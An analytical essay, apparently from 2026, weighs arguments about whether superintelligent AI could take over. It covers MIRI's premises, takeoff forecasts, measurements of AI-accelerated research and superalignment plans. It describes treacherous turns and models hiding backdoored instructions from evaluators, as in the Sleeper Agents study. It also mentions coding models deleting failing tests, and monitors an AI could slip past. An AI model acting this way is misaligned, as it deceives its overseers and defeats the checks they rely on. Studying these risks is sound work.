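In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that machines beat people at chess because people are slow, but that few real tasks depend on that kind of speed. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is chance. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Sam Altman, in a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025),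 instead expects AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence.

The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP support MIRI's first premise in at least one field. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about forecasting, because elections, unlike proofs, involve luck. But an AI could gain power without being an outstanding forecaster. Computer security, for example, is more like mathematics than politics, because an attack either works or fails.

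### A decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The amount of technology needed for such a lead depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

MIRI asks readers to imagine superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant human scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. Each week would give them nearly two hundred years to think. They would win a war for the same reason a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. The 11th-century commanders could not have prepared for air strikes, because they had no idea aircraft were possible.

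This imaginary nation is a population of fast von Neumann-level minds, none cleverer than a brilliant human. Genewein and colleagues would call a population like this a superintelligence. So MIRI's minimum case for the second premise does not depend on thoughts that no person could have, although MIRI expects a real superintelligence to have them. In Karnofsky's case, the AIs win through their numbers and the access people have given them, while in MIRI's they win by inventing better technology.

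Inventing technology usually takes experiments as well as thought. MIRI accepts that this limits how much faster thinking would help, just as a car that is a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But space probe designers already manage with few tests by planning carefully and running simulations first, because each test is so expensive. A very fast mind could approach every project that way. MIRI also expects it to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-sized equipment.

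The computational physicist behind the bullseye framework is more sceptical and believes that every plan for world domination includes steps no computer can work out in advance. Solving the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly for even a few atoms would take more memory than the universe has atoms. Scientists use approximations instead, but more computing power does not guarantee enough accuracy. The AI would therefore need a lot of trial and error, which would take time and which people might notice.

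The need to run experiments would slow an AI that had to work in secret. It would be less of a problem for an AI that designs drugs for a company, because the company will run and pay for the experiments. People would see the experiments but might not understand what else the AI had learned from them.

Grace makes an objection that applies especially to von Neumann-level AI. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She thinks people who expect a slightly superhuman AI to invent new weapons by itself are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do, and so overestimate the AI's abilities by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

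Grace's objection works well against a single system that is a little better than the best human, but it is much weaker against MIRI's nation. If the Manhattan Project took three years, it used 300,000 person-years of work, which thirty scientists at 10,000 times human speed could supply in one year. But most of the project's workers did physical jobs, such as pouring concrete or enriching uranium, which the scientists could not do by thinking. Grace thinks AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over. She and MIRI seem to disagree less about what such AIs could do than about whether the world would face them before it had learned to deal with weaker systems.

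### Rivals and specialists

The commenter on the bullseye framework who thought that specialists would keep any single AI from taking over also argues that, if power depends on abilities relative to other agents, the main danger is that one group gets far ahead, not that AI in general becomes more capable. The commenter thinks such a lead is very unlikely, and so puts the chance of human extinction at about one in a million per year over the next decade.

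The physicist also expects specialists to outperform generalists. The best triathlete in the world would lose a relay triathlon to a team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner, and specialised AIs under a modest manager might likewise outperform any single general system.

Another reader replied that general-purpose AIs improve at almost everything together, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3. The reader added that developers will also train AIs to run large organisations, which takes many of the same skills as controlling people. The commenter compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a child growing from ten to twenty, who improves at everything but still specialises as an adult.

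The analogy with people is weaker if the specialists are all versions of one model, since they could share the same wrong goals. Rival developers might also have similar systems, which is a more serious problem for the second premise. Bostrom thought that being first could give a superintelligence a decisive advantage, but it would need to keep its lead long enough to use it. Whether it could depends largely on how fast AI improves around that time.

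An AI could cause a catastrophe even without such a lead. If it destroyed civilisation and itself in the same attack, it would not have dominated anyone, but people would be no better off than if it had.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" has confused the debate and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

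Grace contrasts a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American has more power because they belong to a rich society. An AI's power would similarly depend on whether people paid it, trusted it and gave it rights, which they might refuse to do. But Grace also guesses that AIs would be better than people at coordinating and at learning from humanity's stored knowledge, so her example is only partly reassuring.

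Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing, and propose to break the chain by limiting the power of capable systems. A company can give an AI only the access its current task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and make its actions reversible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that such control does not seem particularly hard and does not require solving alignment.

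The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that this will produce models so capable that claims about what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a notation that helps to locate this disagreement:

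G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems to do things that matter in the world at time t. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and restrain those systems. Nobody can measure either quantity, so the formula is only a sketch. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to improve along with AI, partly because people will use AI to strengthen it. MIRI expects control to fall behind once people no longer understand what the systems are doing. The gap can also become dangerous earlier if people rely on weaker AI for enough important decisions.

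Some external limits would probably work better than others against a superintelligence. A circuit breaker protects only against dangers that its designers thought of. Cutting off a computer's network connection requires less foresight, but MIRI points out that people build AI to affect the world, and that an AI buried underground without any human contact would be useless.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that competition will favour careful control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. This is plausible for ordinary mistakes. But an AI waiting for a chance to take over would have good reason to make few of them, and its owners would then make more money by giving it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and armies may be under the most pressure to hand decisions to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that even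 if AI's early effects are gradual, its later effects may not be.

### Goals that people cannot check

Developers train a modern AI by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing in its goals, and nobody knows exactly what goals result. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, a goal that produces good behaviour during training could produce very different behaviour once a system has new options.

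Supervising AI is a problem at human level too, but people can at least check a peer's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, evaluators rate a system's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If an engineer rates a bridge design, the rating reflects whether the bridge would stand. If the system proposes a machine that no engineer understands, the rating reflects only how good the proposal looks. In a 2023 statement that MIRI quotes, OpenAI wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that its existing methods would therefore not be enough for superintelligence.

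Some work above human level can still be checked. Computers verified the Riemann proof although no one could read it. A proof has to follow fixed rules, and a fairly simple program can tell whether it does. But no program can check whether a plan to reorganise the world's hospitals would be good for patients in twenty years. Training also cannot cover the worst cases directly because, as Bensinger notes, developers cannot give a system real examples of it killing people in order to train it not to.

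Grace thinks AI might learn human values well enough. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because a future without just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could be terrible. Grace replies that a human face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks wrong without a nose, but AI systems that generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. She argues that a system trained on many examples makes small errors, and that slightly wrong values need not be a disaster.

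But anyone can see when an AI-generated face has no nose, so developers can find and correct such errors. Errors in a system's values may show only in situations that nobody has tested. MIRI also points out that an AI can give the right answers on an ethics test without caring about them, so learning what people value is not enough.

Grace also doubts that AIs would pursue their goals so single-mindedly. A system that ran Walmart might plan and forecast like a good executive without ever considering using nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who will do anything for the company. MIRI replies that long and difficult projects require a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles, and that companies are deliberately building such systems. It adds that such a system would also treat people who try to change its goals or switch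 it off as obstacles.

Even a very determined system might decide that taking over the world was not worth the effort. Grace, for example, wants romance, among other things, but world domination would be a very inefficient way to get it. The decision depends heavily on how capable the system is. For a person, or a single human-level AI, a takeover would be extremely hard and would probably fail. A superintelligence might find it easy, and then even a small benefit could be enough reason to try.

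Some people hope that a superintelligence would keep trading with humans, because in economics even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that this argument fails when the stronger side can gain more by taking what the other has, and gives the example that people did not keep trading with horses after they invented the car.

### Good behaviour as evidence

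*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a scenario in which AI becomes steadily safer over decades as it improves. Early driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians, but smarter ones make fewer mistakes, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A laboratory then tests a much more capable system in a sandbox, finds it cooperative and lets it out. The AI cooperated while it was weak, but begins to pursue its own goals once it is strong enough, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn".

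The turn can happen without years of plotting. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Later the AI becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier helpfulness was sincere, because it had the same goal all along. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI deliberately malfunctions in a way that gives engineers false confidence in the next system, because it expects that system to have a similar goal.

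A human-level AI could also behave well while waiting for a chance to seize power, and Karnofsky thinks it might. MIRI remarks that even people of modest intelligence can do this. But human-level AIs would probably have to recruit others and wait for people to hand over a great deal of power, while a superintelligence might only have to wait until it had worked out how to win.

The bullseye framework gives a more hopeful account of the same period. To take over, an AI has to both want to and be able to, and most early systems that want to will fail. The physicist calls these failures "warning shots". Suppose one AI in a million is friendly and one in a billion is capable of world domination. Nearly every AI would then be hostile but too weak to take over. If even a small fraction of them rebelled, the public would demand strict regulation or a ban, and more money would go into safety research.

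The numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion depends on how often weak AIs rebel. The physicist concedes that a less capable system may not want to take over because it can see it would lose. The AIs that tried too early would mostly be those that had poor judgement, or that faced replacement and had little to lose.

A commenter also objected that after each AI that fails to destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. The physicist replied that making every AI more capable would not help a rogue one if it faced a thousand equally capable safe ones. This is a good answer if the thousand really are safe, but if they have only behaved well so far, they may also be waiting for a better chance to act.

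Early warnings can also mislead people. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper that MIRI cites, Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model hid them during evaluations and tried to work out when to lie to its evaluators, but did so incompetently. MIRI worries that people who see such clumsy attempts will conclude that deception by AI is not a serious threat.

### No second try

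Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. Bostrom thought this would be impossible with an unfriendly superintelligence, because it would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. MIRI says developers will have to solve many alignment problems "on the first critical try", meaning the first time a system has a real chance to take over.

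The pessimistic conclusion requires both that there will be a first critical try and that experience with weaker systems will be of little use when it comes. Many critics accept the first claim but reject the second.

In an online discussion of MIRI's introduction, a defender of the argument compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its owners may have years of experience with it while it is small, but once it is strong enough to burn the city, they need that experience to apply to a kind of dragon they have never had before. Slow growth does not remove the problem. If two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one, and careful owners have seen early signs of twelve and foreseen another six, the remaining six will still take them by surprise.

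A critic replied that every new situation differs from the old one in some ways, and that most of the differences are harmless. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Anyone arguing that safety methods would fail therefore has to say which difference would make them fail and why. The critic agreed that it would be foolish to trust an AI with great power just because it had behaved well when it had none. But an AI may become able to scheme long before it can take over the world. Researchers would then have time to study scheming in systems too weak to take over, and the critic saw no particular reason for their methods to stop working once a system was strong enough to do so.

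The critic's reply is strong against the bare claim that the two situations differ. How much it helps depends on whether researchers can tell if they have removed scheming or only taught a system to hide it. MIRI thinks that rejecting systems with dangerous-looking thoughts during training may drive such thoughts "underground". Satellite engineers have a milder version of this problem. They cannot switch off gravity when they test parts in a vacuum chamber, but being watched does not change how a satellite behaves.

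The defender also pointed out that coding models sometimes delete the tests their programs fail instead of fixing the programs, and that companies keep building more capable models. That is a fair complaint about how carefully companies use the time they have, but it does not show that the problem is unsolvable.

A successful takeover by a human-level AI could also be permanent, but such an AI could fail in many ways first, and people would still be in charge after each failure. If a superintelligence can win at its first attempt, there may be no earlier failures to learn from. So anyone who rejects the second premise has little reason to accept the fifth.

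### What each threat model predicts

If the argument is right, the danger comes from one system or a few, with little warning and no chance of recovery. Defences that would stop a clever human opponent would do little against a superintelligence. Inspectors who read an AI's messages for signs of a conspiracy could miss tricks they don't understand. MIRI rejects plans to use unaligned AIs to align a superintelligence. It wants the world to build the means to shut down AI development before anyone creates a superintelligence.

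| | Human-level threat model | Superintelligence threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A large population of AIs, or people who command one | One AI system, or a few |
| How they win | Numbers, speed and access that people gave them | Technology and strategy that people cannot foresee |
| Warning | Some failed attempts are likely, though they may come late | Little or none |
| Recovery | Possible after most failures, but not after a successful takeover | Impossible after the first serious failure |
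| Useful defences | Monitoring, limited access, human approval and trustworthy rival AIs | Reliable alignment in advance, or not building the system |

A population of very fast human-level AIs could fit either column. The familiar defences might contain it if it depended on its owners' servers and on people's trust. But if it had enough time to invent technology that nobody else could match, it would become MIRI's nation of scientists, and the second column would apply even though no member was cleverer than von Neumann.

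Incidents are also easier to interpret under the human-level model. The Hugging Face break-in is the sort of early failure it predicts. The superintelligence model is consistent with such failures in weak systems, but also with years of excellent behaviour before a takeover, so a period without incidents would neither reassure its supporters nor refute their view.

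## How long the step from one level to the other would take

Karnofsky's human-level AIs need time to become dangerous, because people would first have to give them money, computers and infrastructure. That would take months or years even if everyone were keen to do it. If AI went from von Neumann's level to superintelligence in three weeks, the handover would barely have started, and Karnofsky's threat model would become the same as MIRI's. A failed takeover attempt by a human-level system would also be little use as a warning, because its developer would still be investigating when the superintelligence arrived.

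If the step took thirty years, people would face two separate problems. A generation would grow up with AI workforces, and with the companies and politicians who command them, before anyone built a machine that people could not understand. Researchers could spend those decades learning from misaligned systems too weak to overpower humanity, as MIRI's critics are counting on them to do. People could sensibly work on the first problem and leave the second to their successors.

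If the step took a year or two, AIs could spread through much of the economy and some would probably misbehave in public, but governments would struggle to negotiate a treaty and set up the inspections to enforce it.

### The AI 2027 calculation

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland published a takeoff forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of how AI might develop. They have since replaced the model, but the old one is simple enough to work through by hand. For each step between two milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI help or extra computing power for training. They then divided that time by the *progress multiplier*, how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone.

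They started with a superhuman coder, which does the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Next came the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then a superintelligent AI researcher far better than any human at AI research, and finally ASI.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 1.5 to 10 years |
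| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | | |

The median estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast compresses into about one year. The SAR is the closest of these milestones to von Neumann-level AGI, though it has to match the best humans only at AI research.

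Take the 19-year step. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the work would take 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 years, or nine months. But the AIs improve along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the multiplier rises exponentially, so that after a fraction x of the work it is 25 × 10^x. Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives:

time = (19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

That is about three and a half months. The same calculation for the 95-year step gives 0.16 years, so going from SAR to ASI would take less than six months if every median were right.

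Nearly all of this speed comes from the multiplier. The next table shows how long the same 19 years of work would take under other assumptions.

| Progress multiplier | Time for 19 years of human-only work |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 9.5 years |
| Starts at 2 and doubles every year | 2.9 years |
| Stays at 25 | 9 months |
| Rises from 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |

If the multiplier stayed at 2, going from SAR to ASI would take 57 years. Even for a company whose research is fully automated, 2 is the most that unlimited labour could achieve if progress were the harmonic mean of labour and computing power. The company would buy more computers in the meantime, so the step would actually take less time.

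### Where the numbers came from

The 19-year figure rests on two guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would take 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, to automate the median researcher at a leading AI company, and 5 more human-only years to reach a SAR. The second guess raises the total effort by half, from 10 to 15 years. They define the next gap as twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 to about 34 years, an increase of 19 years. If the second guess were 10 years instead of 5, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19, and the step would take about eleven months.

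The multiplier of 250 has a similar basis. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of 3.25 from better choice of experiments alone. To extrapolate from these colleagues to machines far better than any of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the superintelligent researcher as two such jumps above a SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10.

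The resulting 80% range for the step from SAR to superintelligent researcher runs from two weeks to 56 years, and the range for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. They compare guessing how high the multiplier can go to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it is miles from shore.

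A common objection is that the slowest task limits the whole process. If gathering data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never become more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also make each experiment more valuable. If it chose experiments from which researchers learned twice as much, progress would double even if nobody worked any faster. That is a good answer if much better experiments are available, but the poll of eight people can't establish that they are.

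The deeper disagreement is about a number called r, which fills the hole in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Each time the total amount of research doubles, the value of the AIs' research labour doubles r times. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of total research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

- If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and progress explodes.
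- If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's inputs imply an r of about 4. They report that Tom Davidson had recently lowered his estimate from 2 to 1.2, and that Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the data and computing power that experiments need. Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring progress. Davidson mostly looks at how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider how much more computing power old algorithms would need to match new results. This second figure could be far larger, or even infinite. They suggest, by analogy, that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without ever playing as well as the best programs.

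### Research judgement against harder ideas

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, AI acquires the "research taste" of the best human researchers, meaning their skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Human researchers are then obsolete, and in the third stage the AIs improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

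Coding matters less as this goes on. Even when code costs almost nothing, the company has a limited number of computers to run experiments on, so it has to get more out of each experiment. The speed of the third stage therefore depends mainly on whether the AIs' research judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability can come sooner than the last, even without more computers. Otherwise, the explosion can fizzle out, and ASI has to wait for more computing power.

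In simulations with Lifland's settings, the chance of ASI arriving within a year of full coding automation is 26%, and within three years 43%. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% after considering factors the model leaves out, such as AI that helps to design and build chips. Both sets of estimates are considerably slower than the April forecast, which put the median at about one year from a similar starting point. Kokotajlo considers the model the best available, but trusts it less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will begin.

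The model clarifies the crux but does not resolve it. The third stage depends on how fast research judgement improves above the human range, and nobody has observed research judgement at that level.

### A new kind of AI

Byrnes expects a fast takeoff for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that a kind of AI not yet discovered, which learns more like a brain, will. He cites the human cortex as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex's design is simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

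Once researchers have a system of this kind that does anything impressive, Byrnes thinks they may need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. He estimates that the same step takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*. His upper estimate for the calendar time is two years, in which a team of fifteen could do thirty person-years of work. At the lower end, a system could pass both levels in the same week, during a single training run.

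Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities mostly by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from almost nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before the system was useful, and a system that could reach human understanding could go beyond it with more training. Its developers could also make it larger and faster, and copy it. Byrnes describes the result as "a million super-speed telepathic scaled-up John von Neumann clones". On this view, superintelligence would follow Von Neumann-level AGI almost immediately.

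Byrnes uses Bostrom's formula to explain how his view differs from *AI 2027*. In the formula, the speed of improvement is the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the difficulty to be high and rising, but they expect AIs doing research to increase the effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low after the breakthrough, so ordinary human effort would be enough for fast improvement and AI would not need to improve itself.

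The usual counterargument, which Byrnes associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that progress would be gradual because developers would use speed and copying earlier, to make up for weaknesses in systems below human level. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. But it would be hard for anyone to identify the bottlenecks of a technology that nobody has invented. Language models remained unreliable for years after they became impressive, and few people could have specified that bottleneck beforehand.

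Byrnes also doubts that intermediate stages would help much. Even if mediocre AGIs spread around the world for five years before the million von Neumanns arrived, he argues, the newcomers could still overpower or outbid everything that came before them. If he is right, the size of the largest single jump matters more than the total time, and even a fairly long period at human level could end with the sudden change in power that MIRI expects.

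The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research aids like search engines and programming libraries. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had noticed, but the first proof was far from simple. This doesn't rule out a simpler and more powerful kind of AI, but it makes it more likely that language models will help to find it, or reach superintelligence first. Byrnes thought people would learn "quite soon" whether language models could reach superintelligence.

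### Google DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could all be under way at once: scaling up AGI, a new AI paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Byrnes's argument is about the new paradigm and the AI Futures Project's is about self-improvement, but Genewein and colleagues do not choose between these accounts. The collective pathway could be the shortest, because if a million fast copies of a von Neumann-level AGI count as a superintelligence, one would exist as soon as somebody had enough chips to run them.

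Scaling is the easiest pathway to quantify. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these make *effective compute*, the computing power available after allowing for better algorithms, grow about 11-fold a year, which they round down to 10. If ASI needed 1,000 times the effective compute of AGI, a figure chosen only for illustration, reaching it would take three years at tenfold growth. If spending on hardware levelled off, it would take about four and a half years, and with better algorithms alone it would take more than six.

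Nobody knows whether the right factor is a thousand, and abilities may not keep pace with compute. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times more effective compute than the last, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. Laboratories may run short of good data, though Genewein and colleagues think models could generate much of their own by practising in simulations and in the real world. More capable models may need much more computing power to run. Current methods might also reach their limits by the end of the decade.

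Self-improvement could overcome some of these frictions because it can make growth *hyperbolic*, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Taken literally, hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a particular date. Real growth would level off well before then, but Genewein and colleagues say no one knows at what point friction would take over in AI research. They recommend measuring how much of AI research is automated and how much the automation speeds it up. Outside evaluators and AI companies have since begun to publish such measurements.

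### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have measured

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

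Their estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR tentatively guesses that AI help caused about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute does not explain the change.

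The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Outsiders also cannot check most of the case. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic's private estimate in August was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of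 the company's leading indicators. This agreement is some evidence for the figure, though both estimates come from Anthropic's data.

The speed-up surprised many forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project had lengthened its forecasts in December 2025, partly because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Lengthening them now looks like a mistake, at least in Anthropic's case.

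Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research and development in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That is a much weaker condition than end-to-end acceleration, because AI could be important to every new model and still only offset a slowdown as ideas became harder to find. Kavukcuoglu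 may also have been describing changes since the October report, and faster releases need not mean faster progress. The report is better evidence than the interview because it gives a specific finding about the overall pace.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind could both be right about themselves, since they have different models and may use them differently in research. But if AI help reliably doubled the pace of research at every company with frontier models, Google DeepMind should have noticed, so its result is a reason to be cautious about METR's result.

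### What a doubling implies about an explosion

METR's figure of 2 covers all progress in capabilities, including the part that comes from extra computing power, which AI help does not increase, so it is not itself a progress multiplier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, but allows for a range of 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. At 2 to 3 times the speed, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19 years of work would take between six and ten years. If the overall pace doubled but rose no further, there would be a long gap between von Neumann-level AGI and superintelligence.

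Cotra thinks it is unlikely to stay one. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, researchers would need to be 4 to 9 times as productive to speed up software progress by 2 to 3 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI already makes researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a factor of about 12, though people often misjudge their own productivity. Better models should speed up researchers further, and she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

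That extrapolation assumes that AI will become as good at the rest of research as it is at the parts it already does. A discussion of an analysis by Kwa gives a simple case in which it would not. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and no amount of code can substitute for the other half. Even if AI made coding instant, output would only double, and it would stay there until AI learned to do the other work. A company in that position could look much like Anthropic in October 2026.

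METR's restriction to well-specified tasks matters for the same reason. A benchmark can show that a model solves set problems faster than its predecessor, but it is hard to design a test with a correct answer for choosing which problem to work on. In the AI Futures Project's model, an explosion depends mainly on that skill, and Anthropic's public evidence provides little information about it.

A doubling shows that AI can speed up its own development well before it can replace human researchers, which was in doubt a year earlier, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. If r were below 1, AI could still raise the pace for a while, but progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find. A second doubling, from 2 to 4, without a matching rise in computing power would be much stronger evidence of an explosion, especially if it came sooner than the first. It may be hard to detect, though.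 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

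## Whether human-level AI could make superintelligence safe

If AI stays near human level for a while before it becomes superintelligent, people could use that time to prepare. Many researchers hope that AI will be good enough to do safety research before it is good enough to take over, and that it will work out how to align its successors while people are still in charge. The hope depends on keeping the two thresholds apart, because a system that crossed both in the same week would leave no time to ask it for help. It has four premises:

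1. At some level, AI is useful for alignment research but not yet dangerous.
2. AI stays at that level long enough to do the work.
3. The AI helpers try to do the work well.
4. People can judge the results.

### OpenAI's plan and what became of it

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on a vast scale. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike described the second step as asking this researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence.

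The first automated researcher would have to be aligned too, and OpenAI had a three-part method for that. AI systems would help people evaluate work too difficult for them to evaluate unaided. OpenAI would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods detected them.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded it after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike, who said the team had struggled to get computing power, moved to Anthropic. The team's closure is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether the idea works, since nobody had yet built the automated researcher.

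OpenAI now has a broader version of the plan. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company believes it has met its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028, it wants an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions. Unlike the 2023 system, which was meant for alignment research, this one would do AI research in general, including research that makes models more capable. OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

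### Alexander's intermediate AIs

The blogger Scott Alexander made a detailed case for the hope in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). In it, he explained why he put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 33% and not higher.

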